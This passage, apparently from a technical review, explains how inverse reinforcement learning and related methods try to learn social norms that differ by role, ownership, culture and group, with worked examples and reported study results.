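Q(raise a hand) − Q(start talking) = 2.94 − 5.89 × (speaker is the teacher)

With the added feature, the reward predicts 95% for students and 5% for the teacher, and it makes the film about 10⁵⁸ times more likely than the pooled reward does. The film therefore supports the feature overwhelmingly once somebody has suggested it.

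But somebody has to suggest this feature, and others would fit just as well. The film contains just one teacher, who may also be the only adult, the only person standing and the only person near the whiteboard. A feature for any of these would equal 1 in the same 100 choices, so it would get the same weight of −5.89. The predictions from these features would differ when a student comes to the whiteboard to give a talk, or when a parent sits at the back. Film of a student at the whiteboard could therefore rule out some of the features, but more film of ordinary lessons couldn't.

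The program also has to recognize who holds which role. In 2019 Malle and colleagues considered artificial agents unable to recognize that a particular person in a particular role was performing an action. Cameras and models have improved since then, but mistakes about roles still distort what a program learns about norms. Suppose it attributes 20 of the teacher's choices to students and 20 of the students' choices to the teacher, regardless of whether the speaker raised a hand. It would count 172 raised hands in 200 student choices and 23 in 100 teacher choices. The differences would shrink to 1.82 and −1.21, and the weight on the role would shrink from −5.89 to −3.02. The students' norm would look weaker than it is, and the teacher would seem to follow it sometimes.

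Camera footage may contain no sign of a person's role. For example, a guest at a family dinner can look just like a family member, although different norms apply to guests.

### Exempt, short of time or rude

Even if the observer has chosen the right feature and recognizes every role correctly, the teacher's difference of −2.94 has several possible explanations. If raising a hand and waiting lowers a student's reward by 1, as waiting in the queue did, then following the norm must add 3.94 for the students. For the teacher, at least three combinations of these two values would produce −2.94.

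| Explanation | Cost of waiting | Value she puts on the norm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm doesn't bind her | 2.94 | 0 | −2.94 |
| It binds her and she respects it, but she has a lesson to finish | 6.88 | 3.94 | −2.94 |
| It binds her and she ignores it | 2.94 | 0 | −2.94 |

A teacher who is exempt from the hand-raising norm and a teacher who ignores it have the same reward function. An observer who knew the teacher's reward function, with no uncertainty about β or shaping, still could not tell whether she was exempt or ignoring the norm. The two cases differ in whether the students and the other teachers demand that she raise her hand.

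This problem goes further than the original objection because it remains after the designer adds the role. The machine can then predict what each person will do, but it would have to see how others react, or ask them, to find out whether the teacher is allowed to act that way.

### Watching one person in two roles

The observer could learn more by following the teacher to a first-aid course, where she is one of the trainees. Let p be the part of her behaviour that is personal and stays with her wherever she goes, and let r be the part that comes with being the teacher. Then

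as a teacher: 2.94 + p + r = −2.94

as a trainee: 2.94 + p = the difference the observer measures on the course

If she raises a hand in 19 of 20 cases on the course, the measured difference is ln(19/1) = 2.94, so p is 0 and r is −5.89. If she raises it in only 1, p is −5.89 and r is 0. If she raises it in 10, p and r are both −2.94. As with Ana and her two partners in the queue, the second situation provides a second equation. Twenty choices are few, but if she raises her hand in 19 of them, the 95% confidence interval for p is only about −2 to 2.

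A p close to 0 would show that she isn't just impatient and doesn't ignore this norm everywhere. It wouldn't show that teachers are exempt, because r includes everything that comes with the job. A teacher has a lesson to finish, and there is usually nobody in the room to call on her if she raises a hand. She might also ignore the norm only where she is in charge and nobody can tell her off. r also doesn't show whether her job only permits her to speak without asking or requires it.

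The calculation also assumes that the first-aid course has the same norm as the classroom, which is doubtful because few norms apply in more than one scene. And it concerns only one person, so to learn what to expect from teachers in general, the observer would have to watch several in both roles and see whether r is similar for all of them.

### A reward function for each person

An observer could avoid choosing features for roles by fitting a separate reward function to each person. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) does this for a simulated search-and-rescue team with two roles. A Medic can search for victims, treat them and call for help. An Explorer can search but can't treat anyone, and both must be in the same place to evacuate a victim.

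Their method doesn't assume that teammates know each other's goals. It starts with a list of profiles, or guesses at what a teammate might want, such as caring only about the task or only about helping others. As the team works, the program updates the probability of each profile from the teammate's actions. This imitates theory of mind, people's ability to reason about what others want. The program then runs maximum-entropy IRL for one agent at a time, simulating the other agent according to those probabilities. *ToMCAT* (2025), a later paper on cooperative agents, points out that this avoids computing an equilibrium for the whole team.

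Wu and colleagues set the rewards of simulated agents and generated 16 recordings of their behavior, each 25 steps long. The table compares some of the true weights with the learned ones, when the list of profiles included the teammate's true rewards and when it didn't.

| Role and feature | True weight | Learned, true profile on the list | Learned, true profile missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
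| Medic: treating victims | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuating | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Explorer: searching | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: going to a caller | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

Several of the learned weights are far from the true ones. The Medic's true weight for evacuating is about 20 times its weight for waiting, but the two learned weights are nearly equal. Ana's observer made a similar mistake in concluding that she enjoyed standing in line.

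The program reproduced the agents' behaviour much more accurately than their weights. With its true rewards, the Medic evacuated 2.94 times and waited 8.97 times per recording. With the weights learned without the true profile, it evacuated 2.66 times and waited 7.78 times. However, the results depended heavily on the list of profiles. The weights never settled when the program assumed throughout that each agent's teammate had the opposite of the teammate's true goals. These results come from simulated agents, and Wu and colleagues leave data from people to future work.

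Separate reward functions prevent pooling, but they don't help with a newcomer such as a substitute teacher. The observer has one reward function for the regular teacher and one for each student, and nothing indicates which of them fits the substitute. The search-and-rescue program has the same limitation. Its designers decided which agent was the Medic, which actions each role had and which features its reward could include. If a second medic joined, somebody would have to set the program to reuse what it had learned about the first.

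Fitting each person separately also uses the film inefficiently. If the 200 student choices come from 20 students, each made only ten. Someone who raises a hand 95% of the time has a 60% chance of doing so in all ten, and for that student the formula gives ln(10/0), which is infinite. The estimates would be more sensible if each one also drew on the other students' choices, as in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, where people's weights cluster around a group average. But then the observer has to know or work out who belongs to which group, a problem covered in the next section.

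### A reward function for each norm

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, attach reward functions to norms instead of people. Their method, context-sensitive norm IRL (CNIRL), learns one reward function for the agent's task and one for each norm. It also learns an activation function, which gives each reward function a score for the current state and context. The scores are never negative and add up to 1. In one version, the agent acts on the weighted sum

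φ₀(s, c) × R₀(s) + φ₁(s, c) × R₁(s) + φ₂(s, c) × R₂(s) + …

where s is the state, c is the context, R₀ is the reward for the task and the other R's belong to the norms. In another version, it acts only on the reward function with the highest score. For example, a domestic robot might have a privacy norm that becomes active when it enters a bathroom but not when it enters the kitchen.

The program learns the rewards and the activation function together from demonstrations. When the expert does something that one of the reward functions favours, the program raises that function's score for similar situations. In the classroom, the context could be the speaker's role. One reward function would favour raising a hand by 2.94 and another talking by 2.94, and the activation function would learn to use the first for students and the second for teachers. The program would then handle a substitute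 teacher correctly, provided it recognized the substitute as a teacher.

A designer could instead make the context part of the state, as with the role feature above. Guo and colleagues' objection is that this quickly becomes too expensive. They calculate the cost of one round of planning as

context in the state: (states × contexts)² × actions

CNIRL: norms × states² × actions

Suppose a robot waiter moves around a room with 225 squares, and each of five guests either wants something or doesn't. That makes 32 contexts and 7,200 combinations of square and context. If CNIRL needs six reward functions, one for the task and one for each guest, a round of planning takes about 170 times less computation than planning over all the combinations at once. With ten guests and eleven reward functions, it takes about 95,000 times less.

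The program avoids having to predict how the context will change by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect it. This assumption is questionable for the waiter, since a guest who gets a drink normally stops wanting one. It suits many roles better, because raising a hand doesn't turn a student into a teacher. But people acquire some roles through what they do, as when someone becomes a host by inviting a friend to dinner.

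Guo and colleagues tested the method on a waiter of this kind at a simulated cocktail party. The waiter had to reach the kitchen at the far corner of a 15-by-15 grid and, on the way, serve the nearest guest who wanted something and avoid disturbing the others. The program learned from 500 recordings of a simulated expert. Early in training it approached guests whether or not they wanted anything, but by the end it served and avoided them about as often as the expert did.

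In a harder task, a supply car follows a marathon runner and should drive to a supply point only if the runner stops there for a break. The runner is faster than the car and stays for just four steps, so the car has to judge in time whether the runner is really taking a break. CNIRL eventually helped the runner as often as the expert did, and rarely got in the way.

The comparison with older methods is mixed. With a single guest or supply point, Bayesian IRL and two other standard methods also learned to give help whenever it was needed, although two of the three didn't learn to leave the runner alone. As the number of guests or supply points grew, the running time of the three older methods rose exponentially, while CNIRL's rose linearly. But Bayesian IRL was faster than CNIRL at the sizes tested. With five guests, both methods solved the party task. CNIRL learned clearly better only with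 five supply points, because Bayesian IRL never learned when to stay away.

These experiments tested norms that depend on the situation, but not norms that depend on who is acting. Every recording of the party came from a waiter with the same job, and the context consisted of what the guests wanted. The designers chose the features and the number of norms, and they assumed that the demonstrators comply with the norms. The program would therefore have to treat a demonstrator who rudely ignores a norm as someone to whom a different norm applies.

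When the agent acts on the weighted sum, the activation scores are also hard to interpret. In the classroom, the program could learn rewards of +2.94 and −2.94 and apply one fully to students and the other fully to the teacher. It could also learn rewards of +10 and −10 and mix them, with scores of 0.647 and 0.353 for students and the reverse for the teacher. Both versions predict the same choices, because 10 × 0.647 − 10 × 0.353 is 2.94. But a person reading the scores would conclude from the first version that each role has its own norm, and from the second that everyone is subject to two strong norms that partly cancel out.

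CNIRL is still unusual in separating a norm from the context in which it applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews work on learning norms and reports that most methods still don't separate the two adequately when they extract a norm.

### Owners and everyone else

Ownership also creates roles, but these roles are tied to particular objects. Only Casey may throw away Casey's mug. Guo and colleagues suggested adding ownership to their method, and cited a robot that had already learned about it from people.

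Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns ownership norms from what people tell it to do and not to do, without using IRL. In their example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and is told, "Don't, that's Casey's!" From this the robot can learn that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not pick the mug up, and that ownership is the reason. It could not be certain of any of these from a film of people leaving the mug alone.

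The robot stores norms as explicit rules, such as "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone". When somebody forbids an action on one object, the robot starts with a rule that forbids that action on every object. It then adds conditions, such as the object's colour or owner, so that the rule covers as few permitted objects as possible. When somebody permits an action that a rule forbids, the robot narrows the rule. People can also state a rule directly.

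To apply these rules, the robot has to estimate who owns what from people's claims, each object's position and colour, and how recently each person handled it. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule against throwing away owned things applies with a strength of 0.75, and the robot obeys if this is above a threshold the user has set. The robot can also infer ownership from what people forbid. If the only reason not to throw something away is that it has an owner, and a person says "don't throw that away", the robot can conclude that somebody owns it.

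The person might instead have a reason the robot doesn't know about. The robot then needs a new rule, not a new belief about the owner. The observer in the classroom faced a similar choice when seeing a teacher who didn't raise a hand. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb to choose between the two. If more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with the robot's current rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about owners.

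The system was tested in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, who each owned five. The robot had to learn not to throw away anything owned, not to pick up blocks belonging to person 2, and not to collect red blocks. When it knew all the owners and had an instruction for every block, its rules were right 99.5% of the time. With uncertain owners and instructions for only a quarter of the blocks, this fell to 76.1%. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time. With so few instructions, the learned rules often differed in meaning from the real ones, even where they gave the right answers.

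In another test, the robot tried to collect or throw away all 20 blocks while people corrected it. It started with no knowledge of the norms or owners. It made an average of 6.30 mistakes when collecting, compared with 8.75 for a robot that never learned, and 6.32 when throwing away, compared with 15.

Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real Baxter robot. After one user stopped the robot from discarding a block and claimed to own it, the robot refused a second user's request to throw the block away. When the second user claimed to be the block's only owner, the robot discarded it. The system can therefore represent a norm that depends on who owns the block, but it seems to have little protection against someone who lies about owning it.

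The rules carry over to new people more easily than a separate reward function for each person does. If a new colleague brings a mug, the rule about owned objects applies as soon as the robot identifies the mug as owned. But the robot learns only what it may do itself. It might learn not to throw away Casey's mug without learning whether Casey or another colleague may throw it away. A later section discusses the robot's own role.

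### Learning who owns what

Several systems from 2026 are better at the first half of this problem, working out who owns each object. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give a language model the history of who used each object, along with the role and occupation of everyone in the household. Their simulated home has a father who works in an office, a mother who is a homemaker and a son at elementary school. The robot asks a question when the model's estimates are too uncertain.

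It identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of the 34 objects. A simple rule that the last person to use an object owns it, modelled on one of Tan and colleagues' clues, was right for 58.8%. The rule's accuracy was 100% for objects that only their owners used, 60% for objects that others sometimes borrowed, and 11% for objects that people shared. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to ownership when people borrow or share objects, which is when a robot most needs to know who owns them.

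Most of the improvement came from the robot's questions. It asked about 28 on average, nearly one per object, and without any its accuracy was 57.4%. The roles contributed much less. When Hashimoto and colleagues removed them, accuracy stayed at 98.5% and the robot needed about five more questions. Roles gave the model a useful first guess, such as that the laptop belonged to the father, but such guesses can be wrong in a household where the mother works in an office. The designers also supplied the roles in advance, so the system didn't have to recognize them.

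*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a robot that learns who owns what from observation alone. It recognizes people and objects when it sees them again, and records who picks up, uses or drinks from each object. A language model then classifies each object as belonging to one person, shared, or without a clear owner. On three hours of sitcom footage, the system answered 84% of questions about ownership correctly. In a real office, the robot succeeded in at least nine out of ten attempts at every navigation task, including finding a named person's ball or backpack.

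Huber and colleagues then added errors to the sitcom data. Accuracy fell only to 81% when the system missed 40% of the people and objects it should have detected, but it fell to 50% when they swapped half of the identities. Confusing one person with another harms a program's accuracy far more than missing some of what people do. The mislabelled classroom showed the same weakness on a small scale. Borrowed and briefly handled objects remained ambiguous, and Huber and colleagues suggest the robot may need to ask about them.

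In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied when a robot should ask its user questions. Their system uses the view from the user's smart glasses to ask about objects as the user handles them, such as whether a mug is the user's own. Of 18 participants, 11 preferred being asked as they handled objects to teaching the robot on their own initiative or answering its questions afterwards, although some found the questions interrupted them.

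All three systems learn facts about objects, mainly who owns them. None learns the norms that follow from ownership, such as whether a guest may borrow the owner's mug. A robot would have to combine these facts with rules like Tan and colleagues', or have a designer supply the norms.

### When the norm depends on the colour of a shirt

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn unfamiliar norms after joining a community, including some that differ by social group. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place. The place has a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, and anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see. Each character wears one of three shirt colours, which shows its group. Some norms depend on the colour, such as those that reserve certain doors or seats for one group. After 200 steps, the newcomer has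 to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

Li and colleagues put the group-based norms in a family of 11 norms about sharing resources, which also includes norms about how many people may use something and in what order. Claude Opus 5 completed its tasks without a violation 30.3% of the time on this family, compared with 55.3% across all 50 norms. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.5% on this family and 84.8% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in finding out what the norm was. The best human results were also lowest on this family, at 67%. The published scores cover the whole family, so we can't tell from them how much harder the group-based norms were than the rest.

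The models learned most from their own violations, less from other characters' violations, and almost nothing from watching others comply, although compliance is the main evidence that IRL uses. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that characters had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It held this belief for 56 steps, while other characters made 173 moves that broke the supposed norm without getting an X. Every violation in this world brings an X, so any one of those moves was enough to refute the belief. The model revised it only after getting an X itself.

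## Norms that differ between communities

Malle and colleagues include the community in their definition of a norm, so a machine that moves between communities may encounter different norms for the same act. One solution is to train the machine separately on each community's behaviour. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Culturally-attuned AI* with people from two cultural groups. They compare it to the way a child absorbs the values of the culture it grows up in.

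### Onions for the other kitchen

The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a simplified version of *Overcooked* in which two chefs cook onion soup in separate kitchens for 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns its cook 10 points. The participant starts in the left kitchen, where the onions are close to the stove. The chef on the right has to walk much further for each onion. The participant can help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this takes time away from their own soups.

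The other chef was a computer program, although participants didn't know this. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically clear, but individuals within each group varied widely. The standard deviations, 0.28 and 0.21, were larger than the averages, and group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing.

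In the second round, participants moved to the harder kitchen. Half got onions from a generous program, and the other half played with one that never shared. When they returned to the easier kitchen, those who had received a minute of help shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others hardly changed.

### One reward function for each group

Oliveira and colleagues used only the first round for IRL and cut it into 2,958 short demonstrations. Each starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when the onion reaches the participant's own pot or the bridge. The onion reached the bridge in 476 of them. They trained one agent on the Latino participants' demonstrations and another on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained a fully altruistic agent on the demonstrations that ended at the bridge and a non-altruistic agent on those that ended at the pot.

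They used maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network in place of the weighted sum of features. The network takes 18 numbers describing the game, such as the chef's position, whether there is an onion on the bridge and whether the other chef is holding one, and outputs a reward. Training follows the loop that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers, but it compares how often each state is visited instead of comparing feature totals. If people stand at the bridge more often than the current policy does, training raises the reward for standing there.

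The researchers then worked out how much individual features contributed to the reward. On a scale where onions in the chef's own pot are worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 to the one trained on White participants. It was worth 1 to the fully altruistic agent and 0 to the non-altruistic one.

These numbers could reflect altruism, but they could also reflect a wish to respond when someone asks for help, since everyone played with the same partner in the same kitchen. The demonstrations also end when the onion reaches the bridge, before the other chef can pick it up. Any onion the other chef holds during a demonstration is therefore one it fetched itself or received earlier, so this feature is an odd measure of generosity. An onion on the bridge is a more direct measure, and it was also worth more to the agent trained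 on Latino participants.

### From onions to money

Oliveira and colleagues tested the learned rewards in six new kitchen layouts without further training. They divided the average reward for sharing an onion by the average reward for cooking with it. In every layout, including two where sharing took more steps than cooking, this ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino participants.

They also moved the rewards to a different task. An agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. Both pay 1 or 2 units in expenses at each of 100 steps, and both occasionally receive a salary, which is much larger for the first agent. At each step, the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. Its reward is

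1 × (I have money) + v × (the other agent has money)

with a penalty of 1 when its own balance falls to 0. The researchers set v to 0.27 for one agent and 0.08 for the other, and the agent with 0.27 donated more often.

The first agent's average income roughly covers its expenses, but the other agent's covers only about a fifth. A donated unit therefore keeps the other agent from running out of money for about one step, which is worth at most about 0.27 to the donor. The donor loses far more if it runs out of money itself, so donating benefits it only when its balance is high enough that it is unlikely to need the unit soon. The agents did tend to donate more when they had more money.

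This test mainly confirms that the planning program works, because an agent that values the other player's money more should give more away. It doesn't show that Latino participants would donate more than White participants, since no people played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues propose having people play it, and say that if they behaved differently from the agents, the agents would be culturally misaligned.

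The researchers also specified by hand that onions in the pot correspond to having money. People may not make the same connection. Oliveira and colleagues mention a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

### What the difference between the groups means

Each agent learned the average behaviour of a group whose members differed widely, so that average may poorly describe any particular member.

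The groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women. If men share 0.1 more onions per soup, the gender balance alone would add about 0.03 to the gap of 0.10 between the groups. Oliveira and colleagues confirmed that Latino participants were still significantly more generous after correcting for gender, but the IRL program learned from the uncorrected recordings. In their appendix, they describe the effect of gender as double that of cultural group. If they had divided the same recordings by gender, they would probably have produced a "male" agent and a "female" agent that differed at least as much.

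Participants earned $2 regardless of their score, so sharing lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if helping cost real money.

The study's main gap, for learning norms, is that it measured only behaviour. Participants were not asked whether a chef in the easier kitchen ought to share, or what they would think of one who didn't. Sharing onions could be a preference that is more common in one group, like putting milk in coffee, rather than a norm. Researchers could use Krupka and Weber's method to help settle this, by asking members of each group how appropriate other members would find it to keep all the onions.

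### Treating differences as noise

The simplest way to handle differences within a group is to assume that everyone has roughly the same reward function. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that person i has the weights

wᵢ = w* + noiseᵢ

where w* is a set of weights that the whole group shares and the noise is random and independent for each person. Everyone then acts optimally according to their own weights. To justify this, Noothigattu and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. Speakers of a language know the same rules but make mistakes when they talk, and people might likewise share moral rules that they follow imperfectly.

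Under this assumption, Noothigattu and colleagues show that a policy learned from pooled demonstrations does about as well, judged by the shared weights w*, as picking one of the observed people at random and doing whatever that person would do. This holds for any method that matches the average features of the demonstrations, such as maximum-entropy IRL, given enough people and long enough recordings.

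For example, with three features and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires about 80,000 people, each recorded for 38 steps, to guarantee a score within 1 point of the random person's score with 95% probability. No policy in this example can score more than about 17. The requirement comes from a worst-case bound, so many applications would need fewer people.

The random person's choice may still be worse than the best one. Suppose the members of a shared kitchen care equally about cleaning and about helping others cook, so both shared weights are 1. Someone with a free half-hour can do some of each, which scores 1 for cleaning and 1 for helping, or do only one, which scores 2 for that and −0.25 for the other. By the shared weights, doing some of each is worth 2 and doing only one is worth 1.75.

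If each person's two weights vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, only about 13% of people will do some of each. The rest specialize in whichever of the two they care about more, so a random person's choice is worth only 1.78 on average. Observing more people wouldn't close this gap. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the expected gap is small when the noise is small, but that it can grow in proportion to the number of features.

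An observer can sometimes do better by working backwards from the choices. For problems with a single state, Noothigattu and colleagues look for the shared weights that would produce the observed proportion of people choosing each option, given normally distributed noise of a known size. In simulations with 500 people and options much like those in the kitchen, their program reliably found the best option, even at some settings where that option was not the most popular. But this isn't always possible, because two different sets of shared weights can lead to exactly the same choices even though the best option differs. They construct such a case, in which no algorithm could tell the two sets apart, even with unlimited data.

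The guarantee depends on people being like-minded, which may not hold when two communities have different norms. Suppose half the households in a town take off their shoes at the door, with a difference in value of 2.94, and the other half keep them on, with a difference of −2.94. The average is 0, which would mean indifference, although every household has a preference. The comparison with grammar also fails, because people who keep their shoes on aren't trying and failing to follow the other community's norm. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that a machine that learns from a group may behave badly if the group's values don't centre on a reasonable moral system.

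### One reward function for each demonstrator

Another option is to keep each person's reward function separate and decide later how much weight to give each one. In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl (2021) combined a programmed goal with a reward learned from ten demonstrations. Peschl assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent with each other, but noted that this might not be true in the real world.

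Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, dropped that assumption. Their program first learns a reward for each demonstrator by adversarial IRL, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the program's own behaviour. The program then acts to maximise a weighted sum of these rewards, which can also include a programmed reward for its task. To find the weights, it shows a person two examples of its behaviour and asks which is better. It models the person's choice as a softmax over the two examples' weighted total rewards. After each answer, it updates the probability of each possible set of weights. It chooses pairs for which either answer would make many of these sets much less likely.

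In one test, a simulated robot had to rescue six people lost in a building and also spend time at a fire extinguisher. It had a programmed reward for time at the extinguisher, learned from 50 simulated demonstrations to rescue people, and learned from 25 comparisons how to balance the two jobs. On average it rescued 5.76 people and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A program that learned a single reward only from 1,000 comparisons rescued 5.62 people but spent 12 steps at the extinguisher.

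In a second test, one demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned floors, but both avoided breaking vases. The program could match a wide range of preferences about how to divide its time between delivering packages, helping and cleaning. Peschl and colleagues then trained it using only the rewards learned from the two demonstrators, and answered its questions to favour breaking vases. It still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both rewards discouraged breaking vases, and the weights used to combine them couldn't be negative, so no combination favoured breaking vases.

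This protection covers only what all the rewards agree on. When the program also had a programmed delivery reward that ignored vases, it broke more vases as that reward's weight increased. A bad habit shared by all the demonstrators would be equally hard to remove.

Weighted sums work better for disagreements about how much of each thing to do than for conflicting norms. A robot can split an hour evenly between helping and cleaning. But if it gives equal weight to the two kinds of household in the shoe example, their rewards cancel out and it gets no net reward for following either norm, so it needs to identify whose house it is in. The method also lets one person set the weights for everyone, and it requires each recording to be labelled with its demonstrator. The researchers note that learning a separate reward for each person may be impractical with large amounts of real-world data.

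### Finding the groups from behaviour

Sometimes an observer doesn't know who belongs to which group. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, group unlabelled demonstrations by the rewards that best explain them. They use expectation-maximization, which starts with random guesses and alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates how likely it is that each demonstration came from each group:

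P(group j | demonstration) ∝ (share of demonstrations from group j) × (probability of the demonstration under group j's reward)

The maximization step runs IRL once for each group, weighting each demonstration by its probability of belonging to that group. The new rewards change these probabilities, so the program repeats both steps.

Suppose an ice-cream stand serves two communities of equal size. Members of the first wait their turn 95% of the time, and members of the second wait 50% of the time. If the program's current guesses match these figures, someone who waits on all four visits has a 93% chance of belonging to the first community, while someone who waits on only two of the four has a 3% chance.

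This works only if the observer sees the same people more than once. If everyone visits once, the observer learns only that 72.5% of customers wait, which would also be true of a single community whose members each wait 72.5% of the time. Filming more customers once each would not distinguish that community from two communities with different rates. The three unknowns are the two communities' rates of waiting and their relative size. Three visits per person are enough in principle, because the shares of people who wait zero, one, two or three times provide three independent numbers.

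Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested their method on 12 simulated routes across a small grid with puddles. Five routes came from a walker who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The researchers allowed five groups, and the program found two distinct policies, which the other three groups duplicated. It assigned each ambiguous route partly to more than one group.

In another test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, which ranged from avoiding every collision to hitting every car. To work out what a new driver wanted, the program calculated the probability that the driver belonged to each group and averaged the groups' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. This worked better than learning from the new driver alone or treating all the recordings as one driver's. It also offers a way to handle newcomers such as the substitute teacher, for whom a separate reward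 function per person didn't help.

The designer has to set the maximum number of groups, although later methods can estimate it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* credits Choi and Kim with estimating the number in 2012.

That 2026 dissertation also explains that the expectation-maximization method handles only discrete states with a few features, and adapts the approach to continuous data with hundreds of features, as in healthcare and tutoring software. Shah and colleagues used the same two steps to separate walkers who liked grass from walkers who liked rocks.

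These programs group people who behave alike, and those groups may not be communities. In the cooking game, a program would probably separate people who share from people who don't, and each group would include both Latino and White participants. In a classroom, it would separate the teacher from the students. Neither result would show whether the members of a group demand anything of each other.

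### The value systems of a society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) combines shared and separate rewards. It assumes that a society agrees on what each value means but that groups within it weigh the values differently. For example, everyone might agree on which of two trains is more comfortable but disagree about how much comfort matters.

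They tested this on 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom made nine choices between two routes. The researchers chose three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. A single set of weights for everyone, almost entirely on comfort, matched 80.7% of the choices. Splitting the travellers into three groups, each with its own weights, raised this to 84.5%. Roughly 262 travellers cared mainly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost.

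The program had no data on why people were travelling, but its groups partly reflected this. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared about time, compared with 9% of the whole sample. This suggests that the groups are more than statistical noise, but they may reflect people's circumstances as much as their values, since someone who pays for speed on a business trip may choose the cheapest train on holiday.

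The researchers also couldn't determine the number of groups from the data, because the program always used as many as they allowed. They chose three as a compromise between fitting people's choices and keeping the groups distinct.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to tasks with many steps. The program learns one reward for each value, which the whole society shares, and a set of weights for each group. A member of group g then has the reward

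(weight of value 1 in group g) × R₁ + (weight of value 2 in group g) × R₂ + …

The program starts from a fixed set of comparisons, in which each agent chooses which of two recordings better serves each value and which it prefers overall. The program then trains on the task, and agents compare examples of its behaviour. It uses their answers to revise the rewards, the weights and the groups. It also learns a policy for each group.

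Relying on these comparisons moves the method away from ordinary IRL. The researchers consider it risky to learn values from behaviour alone, because the learned rewards may score the best behaviour highest but not rank the rest correctly. However, in their study of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found that rewards learned from observing simulated drivers could rank worse routes correctly too. The learned weights on three values were less accurate, at 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 instead of the true 0, 0.33 and 0.67.

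The 2026 study of societies used two simulations. In one, 15 firefighters weighed professionalism against saving lives at all costs in five different ways. In the other, 28 drivers weighed reaching their destination, safety and comfort in 14 different ways. The table shows how often each method's groups matched the agents' own preferences in comparisons not used in training.

| Method | Firefighters | Drivers |
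|---|---|---|
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Earlier method that also asks questions during training | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| 2025 method, with fixed comparisons only | 91.5% | 77.1% |

The new method found four or five groups of firefighters, when there were actually five. It found only four to six groups of drivers, although there were 14 different sets of weights, so it can predict most preferences while still putting people with different weights in the same group. It was also less successful at learning what the drivers meant by comfort, matching them 74.8% of the time. Some groups with different weights had the same policy, and results varied between runs.

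The method assumes that all agents share the same meaning for each value, which was true in these simulations but may not be true of communities with different norms. Two communities could care equally about politeness, while one expects guests to finish their food and the other expects them to leave some. A single reward for politeness would be wrong for at least one of them, whatever weight each community gave it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future versions could let the meaning of a value differ between agents. The program would then have to work out whether two people disagree about what is polite or about how much politeness matters, and it could no longer use one person's answers about politeness to interpret another's.

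## Learning explicit rules and using sanctions as evidence

Ordinary IRL combines everything that motivates a person into one score. Researchers have mainly tried to enrich it by having the learner keep people's wants separate from their community's rules, and by having it observe how people react to one another as well as what they do.

### A probability for each rule

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that starts with a list of possible rules and estimates how likely each one is to be in force. They set the problem up as a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act at once, their actions jointly change the state, and each agent has its own reward function. Oldenburg and Tan add norms, each of which is a yes-or-no test of an agent's behaviour so far. Each agent then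 tries to maximize

own reward − expected cost of breaking norms

The expected cost weights the penalty for breaking each norm by the probability that the norm is in force. This keeps what an agent wants in the first term and its respect for norms in the second, whereas a film of the ice-cream queue showed only the sum of the two.

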